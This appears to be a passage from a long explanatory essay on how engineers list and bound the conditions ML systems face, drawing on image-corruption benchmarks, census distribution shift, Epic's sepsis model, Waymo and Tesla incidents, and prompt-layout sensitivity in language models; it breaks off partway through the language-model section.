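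On clean photographs, ResNet-50 made 45% fewer errors than AlexNet (23.9% against 43.5%), but its error score on corrupted ones was only 23% lower. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also calculated how much each network's error rate rose above its rate on clean images. By that measure, the newer networks were no more robust than AlexNet, and they did better on corrupted photographs because they were more accurate on photographs in general.

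In their formal definition of robustness, Hendrycks and Dietterich weight each corruption by how often it occurs in the real world. But their benchmark score gives all 15 corruptions the same weight, so frosted glass counts as much as poor contrast. Like the coverage figures for the computer vision checklist, the score doesn't show how often a team's classifier will fail in use.

The list also has gaps. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that it contains no hidden objects, shifted images or rotated images. Hendrycks and Dietterich did put shifts and rotations in a companion dataset, which measures whether a classifier changes its answer as an image gradually changes. Apart from light JPEG compression on every file, ImageNet-C applies only one corruption at a time, so it tests none of the 105 possible pairs of its 15 types,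 or 2,625 pairs if each type can have any of its five severities.

### From one kind of noise to another

A year before ImageNet-C, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues showed in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018) that training a model on one corruption can help very little with another. They trained copies of ResNet-50 from scratch to classify distorted photographs into 16 broad categories, such as bear, bottle and clock, so random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

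Geirhos and colleagues trained one copy of a neural network on images with uniform noise, which adds a random amount to each pixel, and it then recognised objects in that noise better than people did. They trained another copy on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. When they tested the second copy on uniform noise, it did no better than guessing, although the two kinds of noise look much alike to people. A team that listed both kinds as "pixel noise" could have tested only one and wrongly concluded that it had covered both.

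Better generalisation is possible, because people manage it. In 82,880 laboratory trials, volunteers saw each picture for a fifth of a second. They outperformed three standard networks on nearly all of the 12 distortions, though the volunteers had presumably never seen most of them. One network answered "bottle" almost every time when the uniform noise was strong.

By 2021 developers had found training methods that greatly improved ImageNet-C scores. Most relied on data augmentation and followed the rules by leaving the 15 corruptions out of training. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) doubted that leaving them out was enough. In a small experiment, they trained networks on various simple changes to images, none of which was motion blur. Networks trained on geometric changes still did much better on motion-blurred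 pictures than a network trained on clean ones, while training on colour changes didn't help. This is probably because the training method overlays shifted copies of a picture, which looks like motion blur.

To measure this resemblance, Mintun and colleagues passed a sample of images through a network before and after each change and averaged the difference in the network's internal features. This gives every change t a position, f(t). The distance from a training recipe to a corruption is then the distance to the nearest change that the recipe produces:

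distance = minimum over training changes a of ‖f(a) − average f(c)‖

Here c stands for random examples of the corruption. The researchers used the nearest change instead of the average one because a network needs few examples to learn to handle a corruption. When they mixed impulse noise with motion blur in the training images, errors on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the images contained that noise.

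They compared 512 training recipes, one for every subset of nine basic changes. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, though not for brightness, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, where 1 would mean that ranking the recipes by distance and by error gave the same order. They then created new corruptions far from those on the ImageNet-C list. Methods designed for robustness did significantly worse on these, though some still beat ordinary training.

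A list doesn't need the exact condition a system will meet, provided it includes one that looks similar. But calculating the distance between training images and a corruption requires examples of that corruption, so a team can't do this for a condition it hasn't thought of.

### Edited photographs and unedited ones

All of these corruptions are edits that a program makes to an existing photograph. In use, photographs also differ in who took them, where they were taken and what they show. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) tested whether robustness to edits predicts robustness to these natural differences, and found a weak relationship at best. The only measure that improved results on several natural shifts was training on more diverse data.

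More diverse data can cover conditions that nobody has named, much as the production-scale trials at the tile kiln included unlisted causes of variation. The team still has to collect data from enough places, and it can't easily check which conditions the data covers.

These image experiments date from 2018 to 2021, and little can be inferred from their error rates about the models of 2026, many of which learned from much larger and more varied collections. The experiments do give a reason to be careful with high scores on ImageNet-C. A large collection from the web very probably includes foggy, blurred and badly compressed pictures, and Mintun and colleagues found that a network needs only a few such pictures in training to do better on similar ones. For a model trained on such a collection, ImageNet-C may no longer test unfamiliar conditions at all.

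### When the same record has a different answer

Editing a photograph normally doesn't change the correct answer, but testers have to make sure. In *Vision Checklist*, Du, Legastelois and colleagues (2022) propose another set of edits: rotating, blurring, hiding or shuffling patches of an image, or replacing its background. They ask testers to write down in advance what they assume about the answer, which a person can then check by looking at the edited image. For example, testers might assume that a cougar is still recognisable after half the patches have been rotated.

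People can't verify the answer for a row in a table just by looking at the row. A census record may contain someone's age, education and occupation, but it leaves out much of what determines their income. If these unrecorded factors differ between two places, identical records can have different right answers, which is called concept shift.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, measured how often this happens. They trained models on census or traffic data from one place or year and tested them on another. To find out why accuracy fell, they compared the two on the kinds of record found in both, giving each record x a weight in proportion to:

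p(x) × q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Here p(x) is how common the record is in the first place and q(x) is how common it is in the second. The weight is large only if both are. A record that makes up 10% of the data in each place gets about 50 times the weight of one that makes up 10% in the first place and 0.1% in the second. Any loss of accuracy on these shared records comes from changed answers, and the rest comes from changed inputs. Liu and colleagues give these examples:

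| What the model predicts | Trained on | Tested on | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to changed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | California | Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Change of address in the past year | Mississippi | Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Taxi ride of 30 minutes or more | New York City | Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska | Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
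| Severe traffic accident | California | Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 | New York, 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |

Where accuracy fell by more than eight points, changed answers accounted for over half of the fall in 87.2% of cases, though the paper's introduction gives 80%. Liu and colleagues put the number of such cases at 169, but that seems to be the total number of pairs they could form. No whole number of cases out of 169 gives 87.2%, while 41 out of 47 would. With either percentage, changed answers were the main cause of most of these large falls. The data cover economics and transport, so the share could be different in medicine.

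Changed answers also make it harder to choose a model. Liu and colleagues tried 22 methods with 200 settings each. In an artificial test that changed only the mix of ages, accuracy on the original data explained 84% of the variation in accuracy on the new data. It explained 19% when the data changed from California to Puerto Rico, and 4% from California to Oregon. So a team that compares models on its own data may learn almost nothing about which one will do best elsewhere.

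Liu and colleagues identified English ability as a likely missing factor for Puerto Rico. They searched for the records on which a model trained in California and one trained in Puerto Rico disagreed most. These tended to belong to graduates in fields such as management, law and education, whose pay may depend on language. The census had asked people how well they spoke English, but the dataset left the answer out. Adding it reduced the fall in accuracy from 10.3 points to 2.1 in Puerto Rico but made no significant difference in South Dakota. The search needed data from Puerto Rico, and before release a team often lacks data from the place where its model will be used.

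A team can try to bound a shift without naming its causes. In distributionally robust optimisation, the team limits how far the data may move from the training data, then looks for the model that does best in the worst case within that limit. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, the 2024 revision of the same study, found that robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. The choice of underlying model and its settings affected the results more than the shape or size of the limit. Robust methods did improve when Liu and colleagues tuned them with data from the new place. This suggests that the worst cases used in training were not the ones that occurred.

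### Epic's sepsis predictor

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the condition is hard to recognise while it develops. In 2018, Epic Systems, whose software holds patient records for many US hospitals, released a model to predict sepsis. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold the hospital sets. Epic built the model from the pooled data of three healthcare organisations, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024).

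The usual measure of such a model is the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues checked the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, which was not one of the three organisations, and found an AUC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%) at the hospital's alert threshold. It raised an alert in 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis, so staff had to assess about eight patients to find one case.

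Epic and the Michigan researchers evaluated the model on different patients, but they also differed in what they counted as sepsis and when they considered it to have begun. The difference in patients therefore may not fully explain why the model did worse at Michigan. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes, although hospitals bill in different ways. Epic also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to those of the US health authorities and removed scores from patients whose clinicians had already acted. Singh thinks Epic's definition was not the useful one, though he does not think its analysis was wrong.

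Kamran and colleagues later showed how much the timing matters. They took 77,582 stays at the same hospital and changed only which predictions counted:

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Those that also came before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

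All three rows cover the same hospital and model, yet the AUC fell by more than the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. A model that takes such orders as inputs can look accurate because the orders reflect what doctors already suspect.

Part of the drop may come from how the AUC was calculated. Kamran and colleagues used the highest score each stay reached in the period that counted. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours of arriving, whereas patients without sepsis had a median stay of 86 hours in which to reach a high score. This could help explain why the AUC was slightly worse than chance.

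The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals, with over 800,000 patient encounters, in which Epic's model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across all outside evaluations. Epic's own figures are at the top of that range.

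A P-diagram for the model could easily have included sicker patients and slow laboratories, but probably not the definition of sepsis, which is part of the ideal response.

### The second version

Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that another study had found its model the most accurate of the scoring systems compared. It also released a new version in 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, each hospital trains the new version on its own patients, using a published clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes. The first version applied the same fixed weights at every hospital.

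The updated model performed much better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The old version, running silently on the same patients, ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Local training may explain much of the improvement, but all four systems had trained the model locally, so the study can't separate the effect of local training from that of the new design.

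Even so, the systems needed different alert thresholds to catch the same share of sepsis cases. Catching 60% required a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis.

The second version also has a stated bound, and the study measures how many cases fall outside it, which is rare. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, because they vary too much. The study therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. This same bound left out 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory but 30.1% at Michigan, partly because of how quickly each hospital can draw and test blood. If the model catches 60% of the remaining cases, it catches about 54% of all cases at Emory and 42% at Michigan.

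By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, according to Epic. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

### Drift, and alerts that change the records

Hospital data can change even if the patients don't. Kamran and colleagues mention a US quality measure that rewards hospitals for treating sepsis early. If doctors respond by ordering antibiotics sooner, a model that takes antibiotics as an input will give the same patient a higher score earlier, even though neither the model nor the patient's condition has changed.

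Alerts can have a similar effect, and they also alter the records that people use to check the model. The 2026 study's definition of sepsis requires a suspected infection, identified by orders for both a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both.

Suppose that 100 patients trigger an alert and that 20 of them would meet the criteria for sepsis if the staff ignored it. The alerts lead doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for ten of the others, whose organs are failing for a different reason. The records then show 30 cases of sepsis, and the model looks better than it is. If the alerts instead lead to early treatment that prevents organ damage in ten of the 20, the records show only ten cases, and the model looks worse than it is. If both things happen, the records show 20 cases, the same number as if the staff had ignored the alerts.

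Wong and colleagues acknowledge that alerts may have inflated the accuracy they measured in 2026. They point out that the rate of sepsis stayed close to its historical level at all four systems, and that the new version only replaced an older one that already sent alerts. These points make a large sudden change less likely. But a steady rate could also hide two effects that cancel out, as in the example. The historical rate and the records on which each hospital trained the new version may also reflect years of alerts from the old one.

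A cleaner test would run a model silently, so that staff never see its scores. Wong and colleagues considered this for both versions but could not do it, because the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care. A silent trial is much easier before the first release, but it can't show how doctors will behave once the alerts begin.

### What the FDA asks for after release

After the Michigan study, Singh called for more regulatory oversight of clinical software. Du and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had already proposed that makers of machine-learning devices commit to monitoring how the devices perform in real use.

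A significant change to a medical device normally requires a new application, which is a problem for devices that learn from new data. In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which allows the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again. In its final guidance on AI devices, issued in December 2024, the FDA recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks.

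This is also a list with bounds, but it covers changes to the model. A manufacturer can specify how a hospital will retrain a sepsis predictor and what accuracy it must reach before staff use it, but not how doctors will respond to the new alerts. If those responses alter the records, a retrained model could meet the agreed accuracy without being any better at finding sepsis. Checking for this would require some cases diagnosed independently of what the alerts led doctors to order, for example by experts who review patient files without seeing the scores.

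## Driverless cars and the conditions they are approved to drive in

The operator of a driverless car can choose the conditions it drives in by refusing trips, keeping it off motorways or calling it in before a snowstorm. A hospital can't similarly turn patients away because they differ from the people whose data its sepsis model was trained on.

The conditions a driverless car is approved to drive in make up its operational design domain. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, classes its system as Level 4. A Level 4 car does all the driving itself, but only in specific areas or conditions. It must also come to a safe stop without a driver's help if something fails, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States. The domain also has legal force in California,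 where a company that wants to carry passengers without a driver must submit a map of the domain that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles has approved. The department publishes a description of each company's domain.

### Two standards

ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, gives companies a common vocabulary for these limits. It sorts conditions into three groups: scenery (roads, junctions, signs), environmental conditions (weather, light, dust, radio connection) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the car's own speed). A company states what it allows under each heading. Like the five headings of the P-diagram, the taxonomy helps a team remember what to consider, but the team has to set the limits itself.

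ISO 21448 covers the danger that remains when every part works as built, such as when a working camera can't see through fog. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers parts that break. ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether the team knows about them and whether they are hazardous.

| Scenario | Example | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Known, safe | Light rain that the cameras can see through | Tests that it stays safe |
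| Known, hazardous | Fog that hides a stopped lorry | Improves the system or excludes such fog from the domain |
| Unknown, hazardous | Something nobody has thought of that hides the lorry | Searches for it by analysis and by driving |
| Unknown, safe | Something nobody has thought of that the car handles anyway | Nothing |

A triggering condition sets off a reaction in the system that leads to hazardous behaviour. Fog is a noise factor for any camera, but it is a triggering condition only if it makes the car do something dangerous. Xing, Jia and colleagues (2022) say in *An Ontology-based Method to Identify Triggering Conditions for Perception Insufficiency* that the standard requires a search for these conditions but doesn't give a specific method for it.

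Xing and colleagues' method follows an error from its source through the system. For example, fog scatters light, so the image loses contrast, the software can't extract the outline of a lorry, and the lorry goes undetected. An error can also start with a clear image. They cite a 2016 Tesla crash in which the camera system failed to recognise a white trailer against a bright sky. They applied the method to a self-driving road sweeper and identified 87 triggering conditions. They tested 20 of these on the road, and eight made the sweeper behave dangerously. That is a high rate for an analysis done on paper, but 67 conditions were not tested, and the road tests could not show how many the analysis had missed.

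### One entry in the domain: rainfall

An entry such as "rain" is useful to a car only if it includes a definition, a threshold, a way to check the condition, and an action for the car to take when it reaches the threshold. The figures in this example are invented.

A definition might be millimetres per hour, averaged over one minute. The averaging period matters because a two-minute cloudburst hardly changes an hourly figure.

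The threshold depends on how far ahead the car can see and how much room it needs to stop. Suppose its lidar detects a dark, stationary car at 120 metres in dry weather and loses 5 metres of range for each millimetre of rain per hour. If the software takes half a second to react and the brakes slow the car by 4 m/s² on a wet road, then at a speed of v metres per second:

stopping distance = 0.5v + v² / (2 × 4)

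| Speed | Stopping distance | Heaviest rain in which the lidar sees that far |
|---|---|---|
| 36 km/h | 17.5 m | 20.5 mm/h |
| 54 km/h | 35.6 m | 16.9 mm/h |
| 72 km/h | 60 m | 12 mm/h |
| 90 km/h | 90.6 m | 5.9 mm/h |

The limit therefore depends on speed, and a single figure for all roads would be too strict in town or too loose on a motorway.

Next, the car has to measure the rain. It could use a sensor on the windscreen, the number of laser pulses that bounce off nearby drops, or a weather service. If the estimate can be a quarter too low, rain of 12 mm/h may register as 9, so a car doing 72 km/h has to act when the reading reaches 9. Measuring the lidar's range directly might be better, and would also reveal a dirty lens. The car could do this by checking how far away the lidar still picks up road signs that are on the car's map.

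Finally, as a fallback, the car can slow to 54 km/h and, if the rain keeps getting heavier, pull over. Any delay uses up the margin, because at 72 km/h the car covers 60 metres in three seconds, equal to its whole stopping distance.

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla about its driver assistance system, the US road safety agency, NHTSA, requests three intervals: from an obstruction to visibility first coming into view to the system recognising it, from recognition to a decision, and from a warning to the system handing over to the driver. Tesla must also state how far away the system can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare.

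Rainfall per hour doesn't measure water already on the road. In May 2026 Waymo issued a recall because, on faster roads, its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The cars had detected the water, so the failure was in how they responded to it.

### Noticing the edge of the domain

Driverless cars can reduce the number of trips made outside their approved conditions by refusing to drive. If 1% of trips would run into unapproved conditions, and the cars detect this and refuse to drive in 95% of those cases, only 0.05% of trips go ahead in unapproved conditions.

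A car can check only the conditions on its list, such as rain, for which someone has set a limit. To detect an unlisted condition, it needs a general sign that something is wrong, such as a drop in its neural network's confidence. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, warn against relying on that confidence. Networks tend to be overconfident, and some common designs can be almost certain about inputs that look nothing like their training data. Average confidence did drop on WildDash's out-of-scope images, but a network can still be confident and wrong about individual images.

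Stopping is also not always safe. One car that waits at a junction is a nuisance, while several hundred can block a city.

### Waymo and the school buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 cars because some had stopped for a bus and then driven on while children could still be getting on or off.

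Waymo's list already included school buses. The car had to stop for a loading bus and avoid holding up "priority vehicles", which include school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release of 20 August that changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car stopped for a bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and made the car drive on.

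Of the five ways a list can fail, this case is closest to an untested combination, but it fits only loosely. The two rules and the new prediction method were all Waymo's own design choices, and nothing on the road had changed, so a list of noise factors would not include them. To catch the problem, the team would have needed to repeat its school-bus tests after every update, with enough variety to bring the two rules into conflict.

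Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October, and between 5 and 17 November the company installed an update that makes its cars prioritize staying still for the bus over moving out of its way. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

The problem continued after the update. The Austin school district in Texas documented 19 incidents, and *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, in Transport Topics, reports that five came after Waymo's letter of 5 November assuring the district that updates were in place. Some of those five cars may not yet have received the new software. A missing update can't explain the incident on 12 January 2026, when a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a bus and then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"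 The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. In preliminary findings, the NTSB counted six vehicles that passed the bus, including the Waymo. Other drivers made the same mistake, but the remote worker was supposed to be a safeguard, and the car might have stayed stopped without that answer.

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA announced a further inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the fault, covering 2,895 cars. Most of the incidents happened after the remedy was in place, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. If so, later changes may have worked where the first did not, although violations that nobody noticed would not have led to citations.

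### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Dark signals were also on the list, and Waymo's cars treat them as four-way stops, where vehicles take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) states that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In some cases, however, the car sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer.

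Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level, answers slowed, and some cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that counted as needing outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the others. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority counts at least 63 retrievals, which agrees with that percentage. The agency also states that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it probably confused stops with cars. Waymo adds that some of the stops were unrelated to dark signals.

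This largely supports the idea that a listed condition caused trouble by occurring everywhere at once. Waymo blames a "concentrated spike" in requests and says the same checks had worked in smaller outages. A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how abruptly such a system can fail. If 800 cars each reach a dark signal every five minutes and ask for help at one signal in ten, they make 16 requests a minute. Ten workers who each take half a minute per request can answer 20 a minute, so no car waits long. If the cars are no worse at crossing junctions but start asking at one signal in four, they make 40 requests a minute, and the queue initially grows by 20 cars every minute.

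Waymo detected dark signals from noon but had no notable trouble for about five hours, and it doesn't explain why requests surged when they did. The sun set at around 5 pm that day. An unlit junction is harder to read at night, so the cars may have sent more requests because the signals were out and it was also dark. Heavier traffic could also explain the surge.

Of the five ways, this was a level beyond its bound, if the number of signals out at once counts as a factor. But a list written for a single car is unlikely to include that number. The list has an entry for a signal that isn't working, and each car could pass that test thousands of times. ISO 34503 describes a car's surroundings in much the same way and has no obvious place for the queue at the company's help desk. The system also affected the conditions, because stalled cars added to the congestion that held up others. Stanford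 CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, and that this is hard to clear up if the company treats each car as independent. The outage had also cut power at Waymo's facilities, so the company had begun recalling cars at about 3 pm.

In addition to the traffic jams, at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, according to the SFCTA. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

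Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces how often they request help. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives declined to give the ratio of remote workers to cars, so outsiders can't work out how large an outage the service could now handle. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told Insurance Journal (*Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025) that regulators should now demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. This seems reasonable in San Francisco, where an earthquake could darken signals, block roads and take down the mobile network, leaving cars unable to request help.

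### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver assistance system, so the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. In mid-2021 Tesla began to move from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It also introduced a "degradation detection" system, meant to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver, so Tesla had included poor visibility among the conditions it expected FSD to meet.

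NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in October 2024, after four crashes. By March 2026 it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's files contained records of further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

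The conditions seem to have exceeded what the cameras could handle, and so to have gone beyond their bound. The more important failure was that the system didn't notice. A stated bound is also hard to find. In a letter of July 2026, NHTSA quotes a post in which Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". The agency asks Tesla to say whether its public claims are accurate, and to list the conditions in which FSD will keep driving, those in which it will hand over, and those it can't recognise. Tesla can list conditions of the last kind only if somebody has already discovered them.

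Removing the radar changed a control factor and probably made the cars more sensitive to this noise, since the radar in the Euro NCAP experiments handled darkness far better than the camera. NHTSA has requested everything connected with an internal Tesla document, "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what the company understood about the limits of cameras. The letter doesn't describe the document's contents.

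Tesla started work on an improved detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had installed the update or in which cars. Tesla has also announced a "direct photon-counting" method that it says eliminates the effect of glare on the cameras.

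A detector with a low warning threshold warns early but also gives false alarms, and drivers who hear too many may start to ignore the warnings. NHTSA has asked what Tesla gave up to reduce false detections, and why a 2024 update changed the warning from red to yellow and removed the chime.

The fallback here is a person whose behaviour depends on how well the system usually drives. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* calls this automation complacency, meaning that drivers who rarely have to intervene pay less attention. A team can test how quickly an alert driver takes over, but that result may not hold after six months of uneventful commuting. This is the fifth way a list fails, in which conditions change in response to the system. In October 2026 the investigation was still open and covered about 3.2 million vehicles.

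### The open-context objection

Poddey and colleagues argue in *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (2019) that no list of driving conditions can be complete. A driver supervises an assistance function with a narrow task, but an autonomous car has to take on the driver's responsibility in an unstructured world, which they call an open context. They conclude that such a system will never be "perfectly valid" and that its developers can't validate it once and for all.

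Willers and colleagues, who work at the car supplier Bosch, give several reasons why listing and bounding driving conditions is especially hard for neural networks. People describe conditions in words, such as daylight or weather, but a network responds to patterns of pixels, and two scenes that people describe identically can differ in ways that affect its output. The world also changes, for instance when manufacturers release cars that look different. Dangerous situations are often so rare that no practical amount of test driving would include them all. Staging them and adding them to the test data helps with the ones people can imagine, but the data then contain a higher share of dangerous situations than ordinary traffic does.

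School buses, dead traffic lights and glare are weak evidence for this argument, because someone had already listed all three conditions. The companies' problems came from how their rules interacted, how many cars needed help at once and whether the software detected its own limits. However, regulators may be more likely to investigate problems with familiar names, so these cases can't show that unlisted conditions are rare.

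The industry usually replies that an incomplete list is acceptable if the company keeps learning. In this view, cars record what happens to them, engineers find the surprises, and an update reaches the whole fleet within weeks, so fewer conditions remain unknown with every mile. The argument has some merit. Waymo began installing its first school-bus fix 44 days after the first known incident, and no maker of taps or brake pads could alter every unit in use so quickly. Poddey and colleagues also call for ongoing validation, so the two sides partly agree.

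But updates can also create hazards. An update introduced the school-bus fault in a scenario that the cars had apparently handled before. In July 2026 Waymo issued another recall because its cars might drive at speed into construction zones on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists two possible reasons: the software failed to recognise the zone, or it put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. The second looks like the school-bus fault again, with one sensible rule overriding another, so fixing one such conflict evidently doesn't fix the rest.

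Miles driven help only if somebody recognises what went wrong during them. Tesla has claimed that its fleet has driven so much that its Full Self-Driving (FSD) system can react safely to any strange scenario, "no matter how rare". But NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, found that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling had prevented the company from identifying FSD crashes consistently, and that crashes may have gone unreported as a result.

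### Incidents and miles driven

Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding about two million a week that autumn, according to NHTSA. At that rate, the 12 school-bus citations between 25 September and 14 November work out to about one per 1.2 million miles. Miles are a poor basis for this rate, because most of them involve no school bus. It would be better to compare how often Waymo's cars and human drivers pass a stopped school bus when they encounter one. Waymo's safety board looked at rates for human drivers before it decided on the recall, but the recall report doesn't include them.

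Waymo's crash figures are strongly in its favour. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* cites the company's claim of 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 91% fewer serious ones. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), its safety chief claims 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, a reduction of about 92%. These are Waymo's own comparisons, from 2025, but a moderate bias in the method would not remove differences this large. Ordinary driving also includes conditions nobody listed, as the production trials at the tile kiln did. On this evidence, the gaps in Waymo's list have not made its cars more dangerous than human drivers on average, in the places and weather where it chooses to operate.

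The record is less informative about the three events. It counts crashes, so it leaves out a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone and an ambulance that arrives 40 minutes late. It also combines many versions of the software, and miles driven before an update are weaker evidence about the cars after it. Tesla's mileage is even harder to interpret, because attentive drivers may have prevented crashes that the system would have caused. Miles driven during the same event also aren't independent tests. The 829 cars in San Francisco drove many miles on 20 December, but they all faced the same blackout and relied on the same help desk, so for this purpose their trips count as a single trial.

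## Chatbots and the behaviour of their users

The developer of a chatbot has less control over the conditions of its use than the operator of a driverless car, who can keep the car off the road in a snowstorm. The developer can make the chatbot refuse some requests, but people still decide what to type, how much to explain and what to do with the answer. Researchers can list some of this variation. The same request can have different wording, a different layout or spelling mistakes, and it can arrive all at once or in pieces. Researchers can vary each of these without changing the right answer.

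### Layout, spelling and wording

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied only the layout of the prompt, which is the text that a person or program gives to a language model. They used 53 tasks in which the model chooses from a few possible answers. A label such as "Passage:" could change to capitals or get a different separator, and Roman numerals could replace the letters in a list of options. For each task they measured the spread:

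spread = accuracy with the best layout − accuracy with the worst layout

Testing every layout on every question would take too much computation. The program therefore used half its budget to search for the best layout and half for the worst, giving more questions to the layouts that had looked most extreme so far. With ten random layouts per task, the median spread was 7.5 points. The largest spread was 76 points, for the model LLaMA-2-13B. GPT-3.5, which then ran the free version of ChatGPT, had a median spread of 6.4 points over a larger set of layouts.

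A layout that suited one model often didn't suit another. In 14% of the cases where one of two sizes of LLaMA-2 led by at least two points with one layout, the other led by at least two points with a different layout. So a team can't pick a "worst" layout from experience.

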